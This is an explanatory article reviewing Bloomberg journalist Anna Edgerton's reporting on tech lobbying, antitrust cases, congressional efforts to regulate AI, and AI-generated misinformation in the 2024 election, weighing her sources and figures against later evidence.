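# Anna Edgerton's Bloomberg reporting on AI regulation in Congress

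## Who is Anna Edgerton, and what has she reported on technology lobbying and federal agencies?

Anna Edgerton is a Bloomberg News journalist who covered Congress and then technology policy and lobbying from Washington. She was on the technology beat in 2023, when senators, the White House and federal agencies began to work out what to do about ChatGPT and similar AI systems. At least four stories on AI policy have her byline. One from July 2023 is about a federal inquiry into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and another from that month is about safety promises that seven companies made at the White House. A September 2023 story is about a closed Senate meeting on AI, and a January 2024 story is about AI in that year's presidential election.

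Most of her earlier technology reporting dealt with antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. Those stories largely covered the same companies that later came to Washington to talk about AI.

### Career

Edgerton joined Bloomberg in January 2013. Before that she wrote for the Miami Herald, mostly on business, health and religion, and worked in Brazil and Argentina as a reporter and translator, according to *Edgerton to cover tech and lobbying for Bloomberg News* (Roush, 2021) on Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves in business journalism. *Anna Edgerton*, a profile from AS/COA, an organisation that promotes ties across the Americas, adds that she taught at a public school near San Francisco and has two master's degrees from Columbia University, in journalism and international affairs.

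Edgerton was a Bloomberg correspondent in Brasília before she moved to covering Congress, where she reported on party leaders and large bills on taxes, health care and immigration. *Changes made in Bloomberg's DC bureau* (Roush, 2019) reports that she became a deputy editor on the Congress team in March 2019. She returned to reporting in April 2021, covering technology and lobbying.

Talking Biz News reported that she later became a national security reporter while still covering technology policy. That change came some time between April 2021 and the summer of 2023. She probably became Seattle bureau chief in the two months after 21 July 2023, when a Bloomberg story listed her in Washington. The Seattle public radio station KUOW introduced her as bureau chief the week after the Senate meeting of 13 September. Fortune's *Anna Edgerton*, a list of her stories that the magazine has reprinted,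 includes one from December 2025 about a proposed tax on millionaires in Washington state. That fits the Seattle post, though a byline doesn't include a job title and she may have changed roles since.

### How a Bloomberg story reaches its readers

*Inside the Bloomberg Terminal's AI* (Nihill, 2025) describes the Terminal, Bloomberg's best-known product, as a service that feeds real-time financial data to Wall Street traders and others. Bloomberg also publishes news there, and because traders pay for speed, a story often starts as a few sentences and grows over the day. Two other subscription services, Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law, carry many of the same stories for people who work with Congress, agencies and courts. Readers without a subscription mostly see Edgerton's work when Fortune, Time or a regional newspaper reprints it, sometimes in an early version and often under a new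 headline.

Her July 2023 story on OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, shows how the reason for a source's anonymity can be dropped between versions. An early version, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT probed by FTC over consumer harms* (2023), attributes the news to a person who "asked not to be named discussing a non-public investigation". The fuller version, Time's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Bot Probed by FTC Over Consumer Harms*, cites only "a person familiar with the matter". Readers don't know who such a source is, though the reporter does, so they have to judge the account by whether the person was in a position to know and whether a document or another outlet supports it.

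Bylines need similar care. Time's copy names Edgerton and Leah Nylen as its authors, and a line at the end credits four more Bloomberg reporters with help. A shared byline shows who is responsible for a story, but not who found the source or wrote which paragraph. A missing name shows even less. When the South China Morning Post reprinted a 2022 story by Edgerton and a colleague as *Big Tech’s US$95 million lobbying spree could defeat US antitrust bill*, it credited only Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government prints a contact line with the reporters' names at the foot of its stories, which can identify them when a reprint does not.

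### The $95 million lobbying story

Edgerton's most substantial piece on lobbying is the story that the Hong Kong paper reprinted. *Big tech spent $95 million* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) reported on 6 September 2022 that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to stop the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had introduced the bill, which would have restricted the big platforms from favouring their own products over those of competitors who need the platforms to reach customers. It could have affected how Google Maps is designed, how Apple Music is displayed on an iPhone and how prominently Amazon shows its house brand on its shopping site.

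By then the bill had got further than any earlier American attempt to curb these companies' market power. The Judiciary Committees of both chambers had approved it with votes from both parties. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and people disagreed about whether it had them. Edgerton and Birnbaum spoke to nearly two dozen supporters and critics and concluded that momentum was slowing.

The reporters did not explain how they arrived at $95 million. Federal law requires organisations that lobby to file quarterly reports stating their total spending and listing the issues and bills they worked on, but they do not have to give a figure for each bill. If the sum came from those reports, which are the most likely source, it covers everything the companies lobbied about over roughly eighteen months, including taxes, immigration and government contracts. Only some unknown part of it went on this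 bill. The reporters wrote that the companies spent the money "as they seek to derail" the act, so readers could easily assume that all of it went on fighting this bill.

Later figures suggest how large that background spending is. In Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Money Machine*, the advocacy group Issue One put federal lobbying by a group of major technology firms at $61.5 million in 2024, 46% more than in 2020. That implies about $42 million in 2020, before Klobuchar and Grassley introduced their bill. The group of firms is different (it includes Microsoft and Snap, for instance), so the two sums are not directly comparable. Still, large technology companies together spend tens of millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying whether or not an antitrust bill is advancing.

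In another respect $95 million may be too low, because opponents of the bill also bought advertising. They spent $36 million on it, according to *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*, an article on the website of NetChoice, one of the trade groups involved. More than $23 million of that came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose president Edgerton and Birnbaum also quoted. On the other side, small technology companies and consumer groups spent $2 million on advertisements for the bill, and Rupert Murdoch's companies lobbied Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Big Tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022).

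It is harder to tell whether the money stopped the bill than to say how much there was, because Edgerton and Birnbaum also reported several other obstacles. Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader decided what the Senate voted on, had told donors in July that the bill lacked the votes to pass. The Senate had a budget to pass and planned only two weeks of work in October before the midterm elections. Kevin McCarthy, then in line to become Speaker of the House, opposed the antitrust push. Two Democrats, Brian Schatz and Ron Wyden, wanted changes because they worried about the bill's effect on content moderation, which is how platforms remove or demote users' posts.

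Lobbying could have worked through any of these. Edgerton and Birnbaum wrote that technology lobbyists were trying to stall the bill until the session ended, and delay is a sensible aim for anyone who expects a friendlier House in January. But the same obstacles might have stopped the bill even with half the lobbying, since most bills fail. Klobuchar insisted that the bill would pass if it came to a vote, and the industry's lobbyists said its backers lacked the numbers. Without a vote, nobody could check who was right. To show influence, a reporter would need evidence closer to the decisions, such as a senator who changed position after a meeting or an amendment in a lobbyist's wording. The September story has neither. It does establish that the companies opposed the bill, that they spent heavily while it was pending, and that people on both sides thought it was in trouble.

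The headlines went further than the text. Fortune's ended with the remark that the effort seemed to have worked. Bloomberg's own headline, *Big Tech's $95 Million Spending Spree Leaves Antitrust Bill on Brink* (2022), made the spending the direct cause of the bill's trouble. Editors usually write headlines, so neither is good evidence of what the two reporters believed.

They were right about the bill's prospects. It died in December 2022. *How Big Tech Defeated The Biggest Antitrust Push In Decades*, which Emily Birnbaum wrote without Edgerton, called the bill and a companion measure the victims of an "epic lobbying campaign" that had cost "hundreds of millions of dollars". Three months of new lobbying can't account for the increase from $95 million to hundreds of millions, so the second figure must cover more kinds of spending, a longer period, or both.

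### Antitrust cases and TikTok

Edgerton had been writing about the same companies for some time. In January 2022 she and Mark Gurman reported Apple's warning to senators that antitrust legislation would harm privacy on the iPhone. As Congress stalled, more of her stories concerned the FTC and the Justice Department, which share the job of enforcing antitrust law. Fortune lists four on major cases:

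| Date | Subject | Reporters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | A coming federal suit over Google's hold on digital advertising | Edgerton, Birnbaum, Nylen |
| June 2023 | The FTC's suit to block Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard | Nylen, Edgerton |
| June 2023 | The FTC's planned suit against Amazon over its core business | Edgerton, Nylen |
| March 2024 | The Justice Department's coming suit against Apple over rivals' access to iPhone features | Edgerton, Kartikay Mehrotra, Nylen |

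In three of the four stories, the reporters had the news before the government sued. Such stories usually rely on anonymous sources, because agencies seldom announce lawsuits in advance.

She also covered the government's pressure on TikTok, the video app with a Chinese parent company. On 7 March 2023, she and two colleagues reported that President Biden had endorsed a bill that could force the app out of the US. Eight days later, she co-wrote a story reporting that the US had demanded that TikTok's Chinese owners give up the app or risk a ban.

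These stories concern market power and foreign ownership, not AI. They help explain how Edgerton came to write about AI, since her first confirmed AI story was also about an FTC investigation, and she wrote it with Nylen two weeks after the Amazon story.

### AI on the same beat

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should need a licence to operate and should have to test new AI models before release. Edgerton may have worked on Bloomberg's coverage of that hearing, but nothing confirms it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, IBM urge U.S. senate to act on AI regulation* (2023) carries only the agency's name, as does a slightly different version in Employee Benefit News, *OpenAI, IBM urge Senate to act on AI regulation*. In the Employee Benefit News version the reporter doubts that Congress is up to the task, while Bloomberg's fuller text attributes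 that doubt to the senators.

Lobbyists followed quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* reported that Altman had met at least 100 lawmakers by the summer. It also cited a count by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, which found that 123 companies, universities and trade associations had spent $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 on lobbying about "issues including AI". That total is close to Edgerton and Birnbaum's $95 million only by coincidence, but it has the same weakness, because "including" doesn't specify how much of the money had anything to do with AI. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told the newspaper that no technology company had lobbied her on what the rules should be.

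No known story on AI lobbying carries Edgerton's byline. Bloomberg Law's long account of that lobbying, *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (August 2023), is by Oma Seddiq and Elizabeth Kim. Her byline also doesn't appear on any known story about the AI executive order that Biden signed in October 2023, after she moved to Seattle. She may still have written about either subject, since reprints often drop bylines. Fortune's list lacks even the OpenAI story.

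On 13 July 2023, Edgerton and Nylen reported that the FTC was investigating whether ChatGPT put people's reputations and data at risk. The agency wanted descriptions of all complaints that OpenAI's products had made false or harmful statements about people. It also wanted records on a bug OpenAI had disclosed in March that let some users see payment information and parts of other users' chat histories. Altman replied that OpenAI would work with the FTC and was confident that it followed the law.

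The Washington Post broke the news, as Edgerton and Nylen acknowledged, and they relied on it for much of what they wrote about the FTC's 20-page letter. Their own source supports the existence of the inquiry and its general subject. The law firm Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) gave a matching account that day, but it also relied on the Post, so it adds little as confirmation. It does identify the document as a civil investigative demand, a legal order that the FTC can ask a court to enforce. Bloomberg's wording, in which the agency "asked" for records, sounds milder. Edgerton and Nylen also called this the first official inquiry into the technology, which is true of the United States at most, since Italy's data protection authority had opened a case on ChatGPT in March and blocked the service there for several weeks.

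Eight days later Edgerton covered the White House. The contact line of Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) lists her and Justin Sink. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI had agreed to test new AI systems internally and externally before release, to let outside teams look for security flaws and bias, and to share information with governments and researchers. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete".

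Sink and Edgerton's story, published on the day of the announcement, made clear how little the companies had bound themselves to, alongside praise from Meta, Microsoft and Google. The commitments were voluntary and partly described what the firms already did. No particular outside body had to approve a system before its release, and companies had to report risks such as bias or misuse but not remove them. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but the commitments remained voluntary.

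Biden's officials told Bloomberg that they would struggle to keep up with AI unless Congress passed stricter rules and paid for regulators to enforce them. Schumer had already promised a series of meetings, starting in September, where senators would hear from AI experts.

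## What did she report from the Senate's closed AI forum, and what came of it?

The first of those meetings was on 13 September 2023, when more than 20 technology executives, advocates and researchers spoke to senators behind closed doors on Capitol Hill. Edgerton's story focused on one of the guests, Elon Musk. At least two versions appeared, about two hours apart, and both draw heavily on one unnamed person who was in the room.

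### Schumer's plan

Schumer had announced the meetings on 21 June in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript (CSIS, 2023), he proposed a framework for AI law and a new way of writing that law.

Schumer called his framework SAFE Innovation. Its first aim was to encourage AI development, but he argued that innovation would slow or even halt unless people thought it was safe. He wanted four kinds of protection. "Security" meant keeping dangerous AI away from foreign adversaries and extortionists, and helping workers whose jobs it might take. "Accountability" covered racial bias in hiring, the tracking of children and the use of artists' work without payment. "Foundations" covered democracy, especially elections. "Explainability" meant that companies should be able to show users in simple terms why a system gave a particular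 answer. He thought this might be the hardest to achieve, since even experts often don't know why.

This list of aims was far from a draft law. Schumer left open how much the government should spend and how to balance private and open AI systems. He expected Senate committees to write the bills after hearing from experts. Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich helped him lead the effort. In July he predicted a package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

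Schumer wanted forums because he thought hearings were too slow for AI. In a hearing, witnesses make opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated issues. He argued that by the time Congress acted that way, AI would have "evolved into something new". At a forum, people who disagreed would sit around one table, debate the main problems and look for consensus, doing "years of work in a matter of months". He also wanted committees to keep holding hearings, and Axios (2023) counted four on AI in the week of the first forum.

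He also said that Congress was in many ways starting from scratch on AI. But Anna Lenhart, a former House aide who had worked on technology policy for several years, said Congress had been talking about AI's harms "forever", according to the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023). If she was right, a lack of information was not the main thing holding up legislation, and expert briefings would do little to speed it up.

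### The dispute over closed doors

The guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former Microsoft chief Bill Gates. Each guest spoke for up to three minutes on a topic they chose, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer said that more than 60 senators came to the morning session. Senators could question the executives only in writing.

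With that many guests, the three-minute statements alone would have taken more than an hour. So the forum began much like the hearings Schumer had criticised, except that senators didn't each get five minutes to speak.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to this. Axios reported that she told reporters the executives are at a big round table while the senators sit there and "ask no questions". She added that technology companies already got special treatment under Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and she wanted a bill to deal with that. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a law requiring licences for high-risk AI systems.

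Schumer's argument from June is a decent case for a round table but not for excluding the public, since a round table works with cameras in the room. Meetings are usually closed so that people will speak more frankly, and rival executives discussing each other's products may well have done so. Still, some of what they said was plainly fit to publish. Axios obtained a copy of Zuckerberg's prepared remarks, and Musk talked to the press during a break.

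Schumer told reporters after the first forum that later ones could be open. But all nine were closed, and the Senate released no comprehensive record of them, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had written to Schumer in June 2023 asking him to open the meetings and publish the briefing materials. They now argue that secrecy contributed to the failure of the AI bills that followed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act.

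That seems overstated. Committees were holding hearings on AI at the same time, and Congress had questioned social media executives in public for years without passing the privacy rules that many members wanted. Some of the failures also have a more direct explanation. Axios (2024) reported that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, had kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation despite support from both parties and industry. Cruz considered the bills an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation, and an open forum would hardly have changed his mind. Hickok and Rotenberg are more convincing about the missing record. Without one, outsiders cannot check what the executives told the Senate against what their companies later did.

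### Two versions of the Musk story

Fortune's copy of the early version is timed at 2:00 pm and credits only Edgerton. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, reported that Musk had described AI as a tremendous source for good while warning of risks to civilisation. One person in the session was the source for all of Musk's remarks in this version. The person said that Musk spoke off the cuff, worried about data centres big enough to see from space, and had raised the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with senior officials in China. Fortune's headline went further than the text and had Musk saying that AI could "destroy civilization".

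By 4:16 pm Eastern time, Bloomberg Law had a fuller version, written with Erik Wasson, while Fortune kept the early one. *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (Edgerton and Wasson, 2023) led with Musk's call for regulation. Musk had by then told reporters that he wanted some oversight of anything that might endanger the public, and the story quoted him by name. It also reported that he had met privately with Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker of the House, and was still willing to fight Zuckerberg in a cage match.

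The update strengthened the story by supporting its main point with Musk's own public words, but it made the source of the warning about civilisation less clear. The early version attributed the warning to the person in the room, while the later one stated it as fact in the opening sentence and cited the unnamed person only further down, for the details. Musk's public remarks do make the warning easy to believe; New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) carried a recording of him saying that the consequences of AI going wrong are "severe". But in both versions the remark about data centres depends on a single anonymous attendee.

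The later version changed the emphasis more than the evidence, dropping both the "double-edged sword" and the "tremendous source for good." In the early version Musk weighs AI's benefits against its dangers, and in the later one he wants the government to act. The later version is more useful to people who follow Congress, because a bill's prospects depend more on whether a famous businessman would accept rules for AI than on whether he finds it frightening. The McCarthy meeting mattered for a similar reason, since no AI bill could become law without the House. Edgerton and Wasson did not report what the two men discussed, and McCarthy lost the speakership three weeks later.

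### What Musk meant by "deeper AI"

In one passage that is the same in both versions, Musk told senators not to worry about things like self-driving cars but to concentrate on what he called deeper AI. The story describes this as "an apparent reference to deep learning", a type of AI that processes data in a way that imitates the human brain.

That explanation is probably wrong. Deep learning is a method of building AI. Engineers train a network made of many layers of simple calculations, using examples to adjust it until its answers improve. The word "deep" refers to the number of layers, not to how profound or powerful the result is. Self-driving cars and Tesla's driving software use deep learning to recognise pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles. If Musk meant deep learning, he was warning senators about a method while ignoring one of its best-known uses.

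Musk more likely meant much more capable systems. The same unnamed person said that the giant data centres would have a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend today, and mentioned "deep AI and super intelligence" together when describing Musk's conversations in China. Other attendees told the AP that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had raised the existential risk that AI could wipe out humanity. These accounts don't fit a remark about layers in a network. However, Edgerton heard the phrase "deeper AI" second-hand and did not put it in quotation marks, so Musk may have used other words. Her use of the word "apparent" suggests that she was also guessing at what he meant.

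The difference would matter to anyone drafting a bill, because a law on deep learning would cover almost every modern AI product, from ChatGPT to the software that sorts photographs on a phone, while a law on the most capable systems would cover only a handful of companies and exclude self-driving cars. As the head of Tesla, Musk had a commercial reason to prefer the narrower law, although it might have covered xAI, the AI company he had recently started. The story mentions both companies but does not connect them to Musk's interest in the law's scope.

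### What the other guests wanted

Neither version mentions Schumer or reports what any other guest thought about AI. AP and Axios covered both. They led with the wider meeting and quoted Schumer's account of its best-known moment, when he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and "every single person raised their hands".

The show of hands reflected less agreement than it seemed to, because the question was so broad that supporters of strict licensing and supporters of voluntary standards with a little federal supervision could both raise a hand. Jalonick and O'Brien wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation, with little consensus on what it would look like. The public also learned of the show of hands from Schumer, who was trying to build support for a bill. AP and Axios quoted the same remarks by Schumer, so their reports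 count as one source on this point.

At the forum, Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed the licences that other companies favoured. This disagreement was serious because a licensing authority could stop a company from releasing a system, whereas most transparency rules would only make it disclose more. Schumer said one of the biggest questions the Senate had to answer was whether to create a new agency. Zuckerberg raised the choice between closed AI models and open-source ones, which outsiders can download and modify. Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harm that AI was already doing.

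The organisers also disagreed. Young said he had joined the effort largely to keep Congress from acting more broadly than circumstances required. Schumer thought the European Union had moved too fast with its AI law, but said American legislation should not take years. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, expected legislation within the next year.

A reader who had only the Musk story would have learned that he feared AI and wanted rules for it, which was already well known by September 2023. They would have learned much more about what Congress might do from the argument over licences. Even on Musk, AP was more specific than "regulatory structure", reporting that he told reporters he thought a new regulatory agency was likely. But AP had more time, publishing at 7:03 pm, and had two reporters with help from three colleagues. News agencies also tend to divide a large event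 among several stories, so Bloomberg may well have covered the other guests elsewhere.

Edgerton discussed the subject again on the radio six days later. Libby Denkmann interviewed her and Suzan DelBene, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, in KUOW's *What are federal lawmakers considering as they work to regulate AI?* (2023), a segment of almost 22 minutes on the programme Soundside. The station's written summary describes the topic as the direction of Congress's regulatory efforts but quotes neither guest, so we can't attribute any opinion on AI rules to Edgerton from it.

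### What Congress did next

Schumer's group published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, which left committees to draft the bills. Jalonick (2024) reported that the roadmap recommended at least $32 billion in AI spending over three years. MeriTalk reported $32 billion a year, which matches the roadmap's wording.

The debate then moved to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research group, said the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing."

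In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years but spare laws on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. Safety groups still opposed the preemption. A successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the preemption and would require independent audits, according to Capitol Releases.

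As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law or a general preemption of state AI laws. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but President Trump would have to sign any bill, and he still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is now challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He also wants the full Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that Edgerton reported was losing momentum in 2022.

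## What did she report about AI and the 2024 election, and was the warning borne out?

Four months after the Senate forum, when she was already in Seattle, Edgerton (2024) reported in *U.S. heads into post-truth election as platforms shun arbiter role* that voters in the presidential election risked facing more misinformation than ever. AI tools were making false content easier to produce, and the largest social media companies were becoming less willing to remove it.

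Edgerton is the only reporter named on the story. The Columbian, a newspaper in Vancouver, Washington, reprinted it on 28 January 2024. She probably finished it about a week earlier, since she wrote that world leaders had gathered in Davos "this week" and that meeting ended on 19 January. This would explain why she didn't mention the fake recording of President Biden that reached New Hampshire voters on 21 January.

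### Why the platforms were stepping back

Most of the story is about the platforms. Elon Musk had turned Twitter into the more permissive X and dismantled its election integrity team ("Yeah, they're gone," he posted). YouTube had decided that removing falsehoods about the 2020 election restricted too much political speech. Meta had a similar policy and was also playing down news and politics on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

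Edgerton gave financial and political reasons for the change. Technology companies had laid off hundreds of thousands of people in 2023, and some of their leaders said they wanted to keep core engineering teams and shrink other groups. Meta alone cut more than 20,000 jobs, which pleased its investors. Conservatives had long argued that west-coast companies shouldn't define the truth on sensitive issues. They were especially angry that platforms had suppressed a damaging story about Biden's son before the 2020 vote, on the mistaken grounds that it was Russian disinformation. House Republicans had since used subpoenas to investigate academics and officials who flagged false content to the platforms, and some of those researchers faced harassment and threats.

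In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court was reviewing lower court rulings that the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment by asking companies to crack down on falsehoods about COVID-19. The Court had put the lower courts' order on hold, but federal agencies had still stopped warning some social networks about foreign disinformation, according to Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections*.

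X declined to comment to Edgerton. YouTube called its commitment to the election "steadfast" and said it recommended authoritative news sources. Meta's spokesperson, Corey Chambliss, said that about 40,000 people, including contractors, worked on safety, up from about 35,000 in 2020. Meta would again ban new political ads in the week before election day and would now require advertisers to disclose material that AI had created or altered. All three companies still had rules against inciting violence and misleading people about how to vote.

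Meta's staffing figure is a problem for Edgerton's argument, because if the number of safety workers grew by about 14% while the company was cutting jobs, layoffs can't easily explain weaker moderation there. But safety at Meta also includes fraud and child protection, in many countries, so the figure doesn't show how many people dealt with falsehoods about American elections. Moderation can also weaken despite a larger staff if the company loosens its rules. Her evidence is better for X, where Musk himself announced that the team was gone.

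The most alarming quotation came from Mark Jablonowski, chief technology officer of DSPolitical, which provides advertising technology to Democratic campaigns. He feared a "perfect storm of electoral confusion and interference" if the platforms failed to deal with viral false posts. He was less worried about paid ads, for which platforms still required more transparency. He was not a neutral observer, since his customers were Democrats and Republicans wanted less moderation.

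Emerson Brooking, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was more cautious. He told Edgerton there was little evidence so far that AI content had materially affected the flow of disinformation. One reason was that people had quickly debunked the best-known examples, such as a picture of the pope in a puffer jacket and false reports of an explosion at the Pentagon. He expected this to change, and thought deepfakes could do the most harm on a day such as an election day, when even brief doubt matters. His prediction is easier to test than a "perfect storm" because he said when deepfakes could do the most harm and why.

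### The fake Biden call

An early test came two days before the New Hampshire primary, when voters received robocalls in which an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice urged Democrats to "save" their votes for November, according to Route Fifty's *FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal* (2024). A street magician in New Orleans made the audio. He said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

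The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting and is separate from the FTC, acted within weeks. On 8 February the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law already barred many robocalls that used artificial or recorded voices without the recipient's consent, so the ruling mainly settled that it covered cloned voices. The ruling also gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing. It did not apply to fake videos or social media posts.

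The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, $6 million. New Hampshire also charged him with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The call supports Edgerton's point about cost, and it came shortly before a vote, as Brooking had feared. But it went out by telephone, so the moderation policies of X and Meta made no difference. Officials exposed it before the primary, which Biden won on write-in votes. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that a human impersonator could have recorded the message about as easily. They also doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning to ask them not to vote.

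### The platforms after Murthy

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Murthy v. Missouri that the two states and five social media users who had sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. The plaintiffs had not shown that the government was likely to cause them future harm through the platforms. The Court threw out the order against the administration without deciding how hard officials may press a company before they violate the First Amendment.

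The decision removed the immediate legal obstacle Edgerton had described, but it left officials and platforms without a clear rule and did not ease the financial and political pressure. On the eve of the election, the advocacy group Free Press reported that academic centres, including ones at Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington, had closed or were scaling back their monitoring of disinformation. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that by the 2026 campaign, Meta and X labelled some AI content but had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. So Edgerton was right about the direction the platforms were taking, and Meta went considerably further after the election.

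### How much AI content circulated in 2024

Her point about AI looks weaker in hindsight. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, which included four financial scams, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

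They also cited the News Literacy Project, which had catalogued falsehoods about the American election and found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary tools, seven times as often as AI-generated content. One cheap fake was a recording of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words.

If deceptive content was already this easy to produce, making it easier may not matter much. The harder part is getting people to see and believe it, which depends on the platforms and on what people already think. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) had argued in February that the main technological threat to the election was the distribution of false and hateful content on social media, not its creation with AI. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the final weeks, the invented stories about people eating pets and the false claims about federal hurricane relief, fit that view.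 The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. Stricter moderation might not have stopped them, though, since Donald Trump repeated the pet story in a televised debate.

WIRED's list can't show how common AI content was, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and reported. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues, which estimated that about 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated. That estimate is compatible with WIRED's list, because a joke or a flattering portrait of a candidate counts towards the 12% but would seldom make the news.

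### Whether it changed votes

None of these counts measures an effect on votes. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, came closer by looking at who saw the material. It identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during European elections in 2024 and found almost no evidence that they affected the results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The people who saw them mostly already agreed with the message. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

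Evidence is lacking partly because researchers lack data. To know whether a deepfake changed votes, they would have to find out who saw it and compare them with similar people who didn't. But they had lost access to large-scale data on what users experience on social media, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. The studies make a large effect in 2024 unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small one.

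Deepfakes may also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing misleading views of candidates. People may also stop believing genuine recordings, which would let politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a real danger but did not try to measure it.

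### From 2024 to the 2026 midterms

The 2024 election was fairly quiet partly because campaigns held back. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, and reported that only a handful of candidates were using AI. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out.

Canada's 2025 federal election also gave little support to the worst fears. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on material from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most of these were harmless or not political. Harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but drew more engagement, so these figures may become less reassuring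 as the tools improve.

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 American candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images as AI-generated. The image figure is unreliable. When they tested the image detector on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-made, it wrongly flagged 5.2% of the set, or about one in ten of the images labelled as real. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of campaign images even if none were AI-generated. Their finding that AI use rose in congressional and state legislative races from 2024 to 2025 is more useful, provided the detectors' error rates stayed about the same.

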